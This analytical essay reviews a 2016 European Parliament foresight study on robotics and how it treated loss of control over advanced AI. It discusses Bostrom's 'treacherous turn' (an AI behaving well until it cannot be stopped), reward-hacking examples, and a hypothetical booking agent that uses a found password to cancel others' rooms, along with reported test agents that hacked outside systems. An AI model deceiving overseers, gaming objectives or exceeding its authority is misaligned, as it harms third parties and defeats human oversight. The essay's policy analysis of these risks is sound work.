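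The dispute was about who should pay after an accident, not about how to keep control of a machine. The experts' point about exaggerated abilities was fair about the robots of 2018, but it had little bearing on recital I, which was about what AI might be able to do decades later. The warning was gone by the time of this dispute, and neither side had a reason to bring it up.

### The vote and the Commission's answer

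The Parliament has published two results for the vote of 16 February 2017. Its procedure summary gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, while its press release of the same day gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Both results show a large majority. The totals differ by only five members, and members often vote separately on parts of a text, so one result may be from a different vote on the resolution.

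Delvaux said afterwards that she was pleased but also disappointed. She blamed the centre-right, liberal and conservative groups for refusing to consider how robots might affect the job market, a complaint that did not concern recital I.

The Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that members had asked for. It began consulting the public about liability for robots and connected devices on 10 January 2017, two days before the committee voted, so the resolution can't have prompted the consultation. In its strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018), it promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive, a report on gaps in the liability rules, and ethical guidelines. It did not create a register of advanced robots or a separate agency for them. In 2022 it proposed a directive on liability for AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

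In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a group of experts appointed by the Commission concluded that autonomous systems don't need legal personality, or "electronic personhood", because the law can attribute the harm they cause to existing persons or bodies. The Parliament came round to the same view in October 2020, in a resolution on liability for AI drafted by its member Axel Voss, which states that AI systems have no legal personality.

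The warning about superior AI reappeared, less prominently, in the ethical guidelines that another group of experts wrote for the Commission. The group's draft of December 2018 included a section on longer-term concerns, with a general AI that improves itself without supervision as one example. The group thought this very unlikely at the time but potentially very harmful, and admitted that its members disagreed sharply about the section. In the final version of April 2019, it kept a general remark that such concerns deserve attention and moved general AI and superintelligence to a footnote, with the comment that many people consider them unrealistic.

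## How far the study went toward autonomous AI, loss of control and long-term risk

The foresight study's main report doesn't appear to contain anything like recital I, Delvaux's warning that superior AI might threaten human control and survival. It does contain several brief remarks about machines that people can't predict, test or restrain. Subjects missing from the main report may still come up in the experts' full papers, which are annexed after its 48 pages. The paper on security, by Henshaw and van Barneveld, is on pages 64 to 74.

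People mean at least three things by "control" when they talk about robots. A judge may ask who controlled a car to decide who pays for an accident. An operator wants to know whether she can predict what a machine will do and stop it if necessary. The third meaning, which one might call collective control, is much broader and concerns whether humanity can still direct its technology.

One of these can exist without the others. A company can be fully liable for a machine that nobody can stop. And if a city depends on a million delivery robots for its food, every robot may have a working stop button, but the city can't stop them all without leaving people hungry.

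### Machines that operators can't predict or restrain

Liability comes up throughout the study's legal part, and Van Woensel and McCormack called it the main legal question that autonomous robots would raise. But the study's remarks on autonomy are mostly about operators.

The study's most alarming phrase describes robots that act "without ethical and operational constraints". An ethical constraint might forbid a security robot to use force against a child, and an operational one might keep it inside a fence or make it return to base after an hour. Developers could build in the missing constraints, but this wouldn't help if a machine found a way round them, or if its training had given it aims that its developers didn't intend. People who worry about loss of control mostly have cases like these last two in mind.

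In August 2016 Van Woensel and McCormack asked whether governments should make a particular ethical code compulsory for such machines. By November they had noticed that robot ethics is hard to harmonise because what is right depends on the context. For example, a guard robot forbidden to touch anyone would have to let a toddler walk into a pond. They didn't propose a way for a legislature to deal with this.

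The study's staff also wanted systems to be predictable, mainly for the sake of people who work near them. In the same November article, Van Woensel and McCormack wrote that the ability to control these systems needs study, which is nearly a request for research on loss of control. They then turned at once to how people should program a robot's ethics and who should be responsible for it. The programming question matters only if the robot will follow its instructions.

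Predictability is also a poor test of control for very capable systems. In March 2016, three weeks after the study's second workshop, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its engineers couldn't predict its moves. If they could, they could have beaten Lee themselves. But they knew that it would play to win at Go and do nothing else, and they could switch it off. When a system is better than people at its task, a parliament can sensibly demand limits on what it may do and a reliable way to stop it, but not that someone foresee each action.

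The study also mentions systems that defeat official tests. This was a topical worry because of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015, four months before the study's first workshop. People had written the cheating software, so there was a company to punish. The EU was also already introducing emissions tests on the road, which are harder to recognise.

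This remark comes closer than the others about operators to the literature on loss of control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI has aims its developers wouldn't approve of, and understands that they will correct it if they find out. It then has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to pursue its own aims only once nobody can stop it. Nobody at the company would have written the cheat or known about it, so the threat of a fine would do little to prevent it. There might be no equivalent of a road test either, because the dangerous behaviour would begin only when it was too late to correct.

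Workshop participants were already discussing software that fools its examiners, so to reach this argument they had to change only the assumption that a person wrote the deceptive code. They could still reasonably have found the argument far-fetched, because in 2016 it was about machines that didn't exist.

### Handing things over

The study also refers, more vaguely, to technologies that take things "out of our hands". This may only mean that people lose skills, as drivers who always follow an app stop learning the way. It could also describe a slow loss of collective control. Suppose a bank lets software decide on loans, or a hospital lets it decide which patients to see first. At first, each can go back to the old method. After fifteen years this is harder, because the staff who knew the old method have retired and competitors that rely on software are cheaper.

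Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later worked out a version of this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that AI could remove this need without any machine rebelling. The study's contributors had described choices that are "smart for one" and "dumb for all", an idea that is useful for such an analysis. They applied it to how people travel and consume, but don't seem to have applied it to the decisions people hand over to machines.

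The study also raises the question of what makes humans human if AI develops substantially. "Substantially" is vague, but this is one of the few places where major progress in AI is the starting point and not just a reason why cars or factories improve. If software writes good songs and comforts the dying, people may need a new account of what makes them special. This effect on identity is a real soft impact, and some people would find it more disturbing than unemployment. But the same starting point leads just as naturally to the question of who would make the important decisions, since people could keep a secure sense of being human and still have no say in those decisions.

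The workshop questions included robots with feelings or rights, as a matter of what people might owe to robots. Robot rights would also affect control, because a right limits what others may do to its holder. If a robot had a right to continue running, an owner who switched it off would break the law, and the kill switches in Delvaux's model licence would need a legal exception. A legal committee considering robot rights would therefore want to know that its decision would partly determine who may switch a robot off. This doesn't settle whether robots should have rights. If a robot could suffer, its owner's convenience would be a weak reason to ignore that.

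The study does not attach a probability to any of these three remarks, which is normal for a foresight study. The main report also does not seem to offer a mechanism or a remedy for any of them.

### The cyborgs

The study comes closest to discussing superior intelligence in a brief item on the "control of super smart, quick, strong cyborgs". The study's staff judged this to be one of the concerns that law could not address.

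The worry about "super smart" cyborgs differs from the usual worry about AI because cyborgs are partly human, but the phrase suggests minds well beyond the ordinary human range. Bostrom had considered brain implants as one route to superintelligence and thought them less promising than AI, because brain surgery is dangerous and a healthy person can get most of the benefit from a computer outside the skull.

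The staff's usual reason was that there are disputes over harm, accountability and public concern. That fits family visits to a care home much better than it fits cyborgs. If there were people whom nobody else could restrain, hardly anyone would call that harmless or a private matter.

A cyborg is also the easiest case on the list for existing law, because a cyborg is a person. The police can arrest a cyborg who commits a crime, and criminal law has always had to deal with people who are stronger or cleverer than most police officers. Legislators can regulate the implants too. In 2017 the EU extended its rules on medical devices to some brain-stimulation equipment that has no medical purpose.

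The harder legal problem is what "control" would mean for people who have done nothing wrong. Marta, an invented office worker, wears a motorised suit to walk to work, and a later model might make her stronger than her colleagues. If a government monitored her for that strength, it would be restricting her freedom because of what she could do. The Parliament has a civil liberties committee for such questions.

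Law would fail only if cyborgs became so capable that courts and police couldn't enforce it against them. This would be full loss of control, but to enhanced people instead of AI. The study should have either explained this item or deleted it, because a member of parliament can't tell from a bare list entry whether it is a serious warning or just an idea someone raised at a workshop.

### What others had published by June 2016

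The worry about machines taking over was decades old by 2016. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recall a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists, among other things, about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

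Unlike such polls, Bostrom's 2014 book explained how advanced AI could cause harm. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and argued that it could be dangerous without being hostile. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and if nobody switched it off or changed the goal. Developers could limit what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, or try to shape its goals, but Bostrom found serious problems with both approaches. There was little experimental evidence for any of this in 2014, and critics could fairly object that he had drawn many conclusions from a few assumptions about how an intelligent machine would pursue goals.

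In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it. The accompanying research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), is a better comparison for the study than Bostrom's book because it discusses many of the same topics. It begins with jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out that if such cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. They also cite the engineering theory of cyber-physical systems.

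They then divide the problem of building a reliable machine into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity is about whether the specification was right. Security means keeping attackers out. They put the fourth part, control, as a question: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Verification means proving that a machine's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. The proof gives no assurance if the assumptions are false, and even a sound proof doesn't establish validity, which is whether the requirements are the right ones. Russell and colleagues give an example from a well-known textbook of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The instruction should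 have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of what people want.

The second part of the agenda is about systems that might surpass people in most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues say that researchers disagree widely about how likely such systems are, that few would confidently call the probability negligible, and that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues don't claim that such systems are coming soon, but they compare modest spending on research to home insurance, which people buy even though their house probably won't burn down.

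The comparison with insurance makes their case look slightly stronger than it is. Insurers know how often houses burn down, and a policy reliably pays out, whereas nobody knew how likely superior AI was or whether the research would help. But it is a good, brief argument for spending a little. *AI Magazine* had published the agenda by the end of 2015, so STOA's experts could have read a short text covering topics from robot cars to superior AI before their first workshop in January.

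### The survey and the year 2050

Müller and Bostrom had also published a short version of their expert survey in 2014. They asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. The estimated dates for machines that could do most human jobs varied a good deal between the four groups they contacted.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | Even chance by | 90% chance by | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
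|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The years are medians, and the last column assumes that such machines will exist at some point. The largest group of respondents came from the conferences on general AI and was committed to pursuing it, which probably made the overall date of 2040 earlier. The 100 most-cited authors are a more cautious guide, although only 29 of them replied.

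Even so, the median respondent in every group expected an even chance of such machines by 2050 at the latest, the last year the study looked at. Taken at face value, the answers of the most-cited authors imply a 50% chance of such machines by 2050 and an 8% chance that, if they were built, they would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 4%, which is high for such a bad outcome. The figure is very rough, because it combines a median with an average and assumes that the danger doesn't depend on the date.

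Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines. Nearly 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, and only about 4% chose robotics. If these experts were right, a committee that wanted to know about general AI would have learned little from following robotics.

The years by which respondents saw a 10% chance have now passed. This doesn't show that their forecasts were wrong, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

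### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, came out on 21 June 2016, too late for the study. It deals with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from mistakes in how people set a machine's objective or train it. Its running example is a household cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because going straight ahead is faster and its goal doesn't include avoiding vases. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or turn off its vision. It can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn what she would want from a few answers. It has to try new methods without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Behavior it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

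This cleaning robot is a cyber-physical system on any definition, so the study's focus on physical machines didn't exclude such problems. Its participants came close to the subject when they asked about algorithms that evolve in undesirable ways. But Amodei and colleagues explain how the behaviour arises, and researchers can use each explanation to design an experiment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses this robot when discussing why safety methods for explicitly programmed software aren't enough for systems that learn.

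Amodei and colleagues' technical approach also had a weakness. It sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook the hospital or company that uses the machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of their problems with real cases and concentrates on aspects that such frameworks don't handle well. STOA's workshops included social scientists, who might have been quite good at finding these aspects if someone had asked them to consider the paper's example of a cleaning robot.

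### Washington and London

In October 2016 two official reports dealt with AI more directly. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinated science policy for the White House. It described the fear that machines might improve themselves until people lost control of their future or died out. The committee agreed with the prevailing view among industry experts that general AI was at least decades away.

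The committee concluded that these long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the safety and security problems of existing systems and pay for long-term research. The committee also wanted officials to follow progress towards important milestones and asked companies to keep them informed.

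This argument was mostly right for 2016. Better security and more basic research are useful whether or not one expects very capable AI systems. The argument is weaker for measures that make sense mainly if one does, such as testing before release whether a model deceives its developers. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models now includes an assessment of this kind. But few people had proposed these measures in 2016, and there were no systems to test in this way.

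The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in the same month. The committee concentrated on problems that existing systems raised, including bias, privacy, liability, and how to check that software works as intended. It thought it was too early for rules covering the whole field and asked for a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The commission could have taken up general AI later, but the committee didn't make that a priority.

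The study's focus on nearer problems was therefore not unusual among official documents. But the White House committee briefly discussed the larger risk, rejected the more dramatic conclusions, and still identified something useful to do.

### Whether the study should have raised general AI

The best defence of the study is that JURI had asked for evidence on civil law and needed it quickly. A chapter on superintelligence would have taken time from the experts on farming and transport, whose subjects did lead to laws that a committee could check. The available forecasts were also poor. Müller and Bostrom admit that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to put the predicted breakthrough about 25 years away, regardless of when they are made.

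Some researchers who worried about AI accidents would have supported this restraint. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without bringing in extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. If operators learn to predict and stop the machines they have, they will be better prepared for stronger ones. On this view, the study's remarks on predictability and testing were the right contribution, and Parliament could commission a separate study if it wanted to know about general AI.

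On the other side, the study's stated purpose was wider than civil law. Van Woensel and colleagues wrote that it should help members anticipate concerns about "developments in CPS, robotics and artificial intelligence", and it looked ahead to 2050. The study used scenarios precisely because nobody could make good forecasts, so a poor forecast isn't much of an excuse for leaving out general AI. Its contributors also included robots with feelings and cyborgs, so they can't have excluded general AI merely because it was speculative.

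They also offered the study to other committees as a tool for preparing opinions on Delvaux's draft, which contained recital I. Members had to decide in the autumn whether to keep, shorten or delete the recital's warning, but the main report did not include the survey, Bostrom's argument or the objections to either. The study's contributors may not have known about the recital while writing. But the Scientific Foresight Unit helped with the charter attached to the same draft, so someone on its staff had a fair chance of seeing the recital.

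The study could have included general AI in its list of laws to review, even though no law dealt with it. In 2016 the EU funded research under Regulation 1291/2013, which set up the Horizon 2020 programme. An entry on general AI could have followed the same pattern as the rest of the list, with how people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves as the issue, the committee for industry and research as the committee, and the Horizon 2020 regulation or its successor as the act.

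The defence is a convincing reason to leave out a whole chapter or a fifth scenario, but a much less convincing reason to leave out a page. A page would have been enough to explain why some researchers were worried, give the survey dates with their weaknesses, and suggest research on control. Members might have ignored it, as they largely ignored the warning in recital I, but it would have taken about as much space as a proper explanation of the cyborgs.

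## What the method could and could not bring to light

Organisations often assess a new technology with a risk table, in which they list each possible harm and estimate how likely and serious it is. This works well for faulty brakes in a self-driving car. But if a daughter visits her mother less often because a robot seal keeps her mother content, the table would probably leave out that loss because nobody can put a number on it.

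Such a change can even appear as an improvement in a risk table. If doctors start deferring to an AI that makes fewer mistakes, the row for wrong diagnoses looks better, but the table has no row for the doctors' loss of authority. STOA's workshop participants asked about care and authority, and about how technology might change the idea of disability, because the facilitators wanted to hear about norms and relationships as well as injuries. Scholars had already written about most of these effects, but a legal committee would rarely have seen their work.

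Kritikos's legal step had a more practical benefit. An official on the transport committee could use the European Parliamentary Research Service's list to see which acts to reread. Delvaux's warning about superior AI came with no such list, so members could delete most of it without dropping any planned work.

### A booking agent

Following a single concern through the method makes its weaknesses easier to see. Suppose that in January 2016 someone at STOA is worried about general-purpose software agents, programs that can carry out many kinds of computer tasks by themselves. She imagines a conference organiser in 2030 who gives an agent access to her email and tells it to find 40 rooms at a particular Lisbon hotel. The hotel is full, but the agent finds a former hotel employee's password in an old email. It logs in to the booking system, cancels a wedding party's rooms and takes them, and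 the organiser only finds out when the bride's father calls her.

The topic would already have been an obstacle, because the agent has no body and so was nominally outside a study of cyber-physical systems. Delvaux made the same distinction, and Future Timeline (2017) quotes her as saying, "We define robots as physical machines". This suggests that the staff would have rejected the concern, but the inference is uncertain because the study's stated purpose also mentioned AI.

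Each of the seven papers in the horizon scan covered one area of application. A software agent that can both book hotel rooms and order spare parts for a factory could be used in every area but is specific to none, so each expert could reasonably leave it to a colleague. A professor of farm robotics was the right person to ask about farming, but he had no particular reason to write about software that reads email. Henshaw and van Barneveld came closest with their paper on security, and they or another expert may well have mentioned software that acts on its own. The documents show how STOA divided the work, but the gap between the areas is an inference from that division.

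The envisioning workshop was probably the best chance to raise the concern, because anyone present could raise anything. The concern fit under several headings of the STEEPED checklist, but those headings sort effects by kind, and none prompts people to ask how bad an effect could get or what would cause it. "Software cancels a wedding party's rooms" and "software shuts down a power grid" might be listed as two separate fears, one trivial and one far-fetched, although the same fault could cause both. The scenario writers assigned no probabilities, and the published descriptions of the method don't mention a ranking by severity. If there was no ranking, the fears to pursue had to be chosen some other way, and in a workshop that choice often depends on how vivid an idea is or how many people agree with it.

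People at such workshops also tend to expect too little change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people reported that they had changed a good deal in the past ten years and expected to change much less in the next ten. They were judging themselves, so the result may not carry over to a group judging society in 2050, but it is a reason to be wary when everyone at a workshop finds a future implausible.

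One of the four scenarios could have included an AI agent, for example one that breaks into a supplier's computer to cut a factory's electricity bill. But a story about daily life is better at showing how a change feels to one person than at showing what happens when a million copies of the same program do the same thing at once.

FRESHER, a project on European health policy in 2040, chose its scenarios differently. According to *Navigating Strategic Foresight in public administrations*, a guide from the European Institute of Public Administration, the project identified eight trends, modelled many combinations of them and picked four for their diversity, including one called "Desolation Health". STOA's scenarios differed from one another in subject. If their developers had instead written four versions of the same Europe that differed in how capable AI had become, at least one version would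 have contained very capable software, and nobody would have had to claim that it was likely.

Legal backcasting would have worked rather well on the agent, if the concern had got that far. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to break into a computer system intentionally, but the conference organiser didn't intend a break-in, and a court can't convict a program. Kritikos could have matched this problem to the directive and to the civil liberties committee. That entry would have covered only who is to blame afterwards. How to test an agent before release, or stop one that is already running, was a research question. A lawyer looking for laws to amend could easily have put it aside with the concerns that the staff thought law couldn't address. This is also an inference, although the staff did put such concerns in a separate group.

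Members made the final decisions. The Legal Affairs Committee cut the warning about control from recital I, so it might not have made much use of a page about a booking agent either.

A concern can disappear in this way without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each of the five steps from the choice of topic to the list of laws, and the steps were independent, its chance of surviving all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is invented, and the steps weren't independent, because a stubborn participant could have brought the agent up again at the second workshop. Still, if each group works mainly on what the previous group handed over, people need some way to restore concerns that were dropped.

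### What people could have known in 2016

Delvaux's draft of May 2016 warned about very capable AI, so the idea was available and at least one politician was willing to put it in writing. She also had more say over the study's topic than anyone on STOA's staff. If her working group had asked for a chapter on recital I, it would probably have got one, so the committee was partly responsible for the narrow topic.

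The other check is what happened later. By 2026 general-purpose models had become the centre of AI policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that agents they were testing for hacking ability broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The agents were meant to break into something, but nobody had authorised them to attack real outsiders. After these incidents, the scenario of the imaginary hotel in Lisbon no longer seems far-fetched.

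Faulting the study for this alone would be unfair. Ten years later, it is easy to pick out the topic that mattered and forget the hundred others that seemed just as important at the time and came to nothing. The route to these agents was also invisible in early 2016. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until June 2017, and hardly anyone expected a program trained to predict text to learn to use a web browser.

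Software without a body had already caused serious trouble, though. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that a technician had forgotten to install on one of its eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm's system had sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike the booking agent, the software didn't choose its own methods, but the case shows how much a program with access to outside systems can do before anyone stops it.

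In 2014 a Swiss art group, !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market and have them posted to a gallery in St. Gallen. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the exhibition in January 2015, and the prosecutor later returned everything except the pills and charged nobody. The case would have been useful to a committee on robot liability, and it was a year old when the workshops began.

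Ethicists had also explained why it is hard to assess computers by application. *Evaluating New Technologies* (Sollie and Düwell, 2009) takes up the philosopher James Moor's 1985 idea that computers are "logically malleable", because people can shape them to do anything they can describe as a series of logical operations. Sollie and Düwell conclude that people will use such technology in unforeseen ways, often before there is any policy for it. Anyone who accepted this in 2016 had a reason to commission an eighth paper, on AI itself, even without knowing about language models.

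Their own example shows the limits of such foresight. Their book discusses a Dutch project to develop an optical chip that would relieve internet congestion. They write that better communication doesn't seem very risky in itself, but that its consequences are uncertain. Optical links now also connect the processors in the data centres where companies train AI models. An ethicist could not reasonably have been expected to list this use in 2009.

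Sollie and Düwell call this problem the control dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change is "costly and slow". STOA's method was an attempt to act early anyway. For soft impacts, acting early usually means having a discussion. For a system that might become hard to stop, it could mean paying for research or agreeing on what signs to watch for. Neither costs much, and both are easy to reverse if the worry proves mistaken.

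Readers can fairly expect a study like this one to include a paper on general-purpose software, and perhaps a question about how badly that software could go wrong, but not a date or a description of the agents of 2026.

### The case against speculation

Some philosophers would have advised STOA not to reach any further. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised the ethics of nanotechnology, particularly debates about technologies that would remove people's physical and mental limits. He objected to arguing, for example, that if brain implants ever make some people vastly more intelligent, then society must decide now who gets them. This treats a mere possibility as a problem that demands an answer, although nobody has given a reason to think it will happen. Nordmann criticised enthusiasts and opponents alike, because both take the "if" for granted.

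*Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, reports that he also regarded ethical concern as "a scarce resource" that people shouldn't spend on incredible futures while actual developments need attention. Time was scarce at STOA's envisioning workshop, where participants had one day for seven areas, or roughly an hour each. Spending an hour on superior AI would have left less time for care robots, which hospitals were already buying.

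Nordmann's criticism applies better to parts of the study than to the subjects it left out. The item about controlling "super smart" cyborgs is the kind of ethics he objected to, and it shares his topic of human enhancement. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Delvaux's hedged warning, because she never treated the "if" as settled.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values*, answered that if ethicists avoid every scenario that seems too speculative, scientific progress will have no ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics will have to stop. The point is a good one about timing, because ethicists who wait until everyone finds a technology credible will usually arrive after its designers have made the main decisions.

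How much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster also depends on how bad it would be. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that software agents will one day cause €50 billion of damage. The expected loss is €50 million, so research that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth €5 million, and a government should be willing to pay €2 million for it. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the same research is worth €500,000, and the government should not pay €2 million. Nobody in 2016 knew which figure was closer. The calculation is even less helpful for human extinction, because the loss is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense. Nordmann's warning is useful here, since the size of a possible loss can make people forget how weak the assumption behind it was.

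*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* offers a more modest defence of speculation, drawing on the history of environmental ethics and looking mainly at computing. The paper argues that speculation can be valuable even if the imagined future never arrives, because it can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, let them frame an issue differently, and allow them to ask questions they would otherwise keep to themselves. The booking agent would have done this for STOA by changing the question from "who pays for the damage?" to "what was the program allowed to do, and who could have stopped it?", which is also worth asking about Knight Capital.

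On balance, Nordmann has a good argument against writing detailed rules for a distant future. The argument is much weaker against spending an hour considering whether any useful preparation would take little effort, especially if the group says plainly how little it knows about whether that future will arrive.

### Ways of looking for extremes

Other foresight methods deal more directly with unlikely but very serious events, and STOA could have added some of them without starting again.

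One alternative is to ask experts for probabilities in a structured way. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert gives an estimate privately, reads the others' anonymous reasons and then revises it. This lets experts disagree with a prominent colleague without having to do so in person. The method also produces numbers, which make a 5% chance of a disaster harder to overlook among dozens of ordinary worries.

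Probability estimates can still be poor. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, debate the risks to humanity for several months in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Both groups were too cautious about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave it about a 2% chance of doing so by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. It reached that level in July 2025.

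Forecasters also answer only the questions they are given. If nobody at STOA had thought of software agents, a Delphi panel would have left them out, however carefully it estimated probabilities for driverless tractors.

**Wild cards** could have helped with that. In futures research, a wild card is an event that seems unlikely but would have large effects. Participants write some down, then ask what the early signs would be and what would reduce the harm. Between 2008 and 2011 the EU funded a project called iKnow that collected wild cards about science and technology, so the method was already familiar in Brussels. The invented hotel case would make a reasonable wild card. Its early signs might include companies giving software their passwords, and programs finding a way round an obstacle when their developers expected them to stop.

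A lively group can think of fifty wild cards in an afternoon, from plausible ones like solar storms to far-fetched ones like talking dolphins, and the method gives no good way to choose among them. Nordmann's objection also applies most strongly to this method, because people tend to find a disaster more likely after spending an hour imagining it. It would make sense to combine the two methods by having the group write wild cards first and experts then give rough estimates of how likely and how severe each one is.

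Role-play is better at showing how people would react to each other. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, players act as governments and technology companies and decide what to build and what to regulate. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described this approach in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). Members of the Parliament could have played the booking agent's case in an hour, with one as the hotel, one as the organiser and one as the software company. They would probably have soon found that each player expected another to switch the agent off.

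A game can only reveal what its designers put into it and the temperaments of its players. If the rules reward the company that builds the most powerful AI first, the players will race, but that is weak evidence about whether real companies would. Games also take a lot of time, which politicians lack.

None of these methods helps much if no one acts on the findings. EIPA describes foresight work by the US Coast Guard that had produced ten policies meant to be useful in many different futures. A review after the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the Coast Guard had been slow to carry out these policies, and that its immediate response would have been more effective if it had carried them out as planned.

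For a study that had to be finished in months, the easiest improvement would probably have been to spend an hour of the envisioning workshop on wild cards and put a rough severity estimate beside each fear on the list. The estimates would have been bad, but they would have given someone a reason to ask why a serious item was missing from the next step.

### How the Parliament changed its method

About a year after the study, STOA changed how it looked for topics. Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Horizon scanning and analysis of techno-scientific trends*, describe a scan in which data analysts used software, some of it AI, to search news articles and Twitter. They measured how much people were discussing a topic, how controversial it was, and how far groups such as universities, companies and the media disagreed about it. Then they picked five fairly controversial topics that STOA hadn't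 yet studied in depth: big data, gene technology, electric vehicles, autonomous cars and the impact of algorithms.

This removed the requirement of a physical machine, since algorithms have no physical form. But the analysts measured controversy only for 24 topics that people had chosen beforehand by "experience and intuition", so at that stage they could use the data to rank topics but not to add new ones. Twitter also records what people are already arguing about. A danger that only a few specialists take seriously causes little controversy, so a scan of this kind will tend to rank it low however grave it is.

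The staff added three more topics by hand: screen addiction, fake news and bioterrorism. Their reasons included members' known interest and the possibility that urgent action might be needed. Bioterrorism is rare but could cause enormous harm, so its inclusion shows that the unit was willing to examine such risks when someone chose to add them.

In September 2017 the European Parliamentary Research Service wrote that scenarios could help members work towards the most desirable futures and avoid undesirable ones. To do that, members need some idea of how bad the undesirable futures would be, which the 2016 scenarios didn't give them. The claims for STEEPED became a little more careful over time. Van Woensel and Joseph had promised that it would cover all possible outcomes, but in her book *A Bias Radar for Responsible Policy-Making* (2020), Van Woensel presents the checklist as a way to investigate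 all foreseeable impacts, which is still ambitious but leaves room for impacts that can't be foreseen.

The book is mostly about the people who give advice. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Van Woensel wants advice to parliaments to be impartial, evidence-based and transparent, and to take account of the biases of everyone involved. SAPEA's *Lieve Van Woensel on foresight* (2022), a podcast episode from a network of European academies, presents foresight as a way for advisers to check their blind spots and trace the indirect effects of a policy. This would have been useful in 2016, because the experts STOA had chosen for their knowledge of robots could have asked what they were likely to overlook, and software without a robot is a fairly natural answer.

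Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily correct it, however. A group of robotics professors who admit that they favour robots still needs someone from another field. In *Foresight in EU policy‐making*, Van Woensel (2024) emphasises horizon scanning, systems analysis, stakeholder engagement and scenario planning, and again urges analysts to acknowledge their assumptions. Her advice to bring in more diverse perspectives would help with choosing participants. But analysts can use all four methods without estimating how likely or severe any outcome is.

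In *Reflections on Applying Systems Thinking to Stakeholder Mapping* (2025), which is about STOA's own unit, Vitalba Amuso and Van Woensel later considered whom to invite. Systems thinking adds the connections between stakeholders to the usual list. For the booking agent, a simple list would include the organiser, the hotel and the software company. A map of connections might also lead to the wedding party, whose members have never heard of the agent, and to the company that runs booking systems for a thousand other hotels. The connection to that company shows how a small incident could become a large one, which the STEEPED categories don't show.

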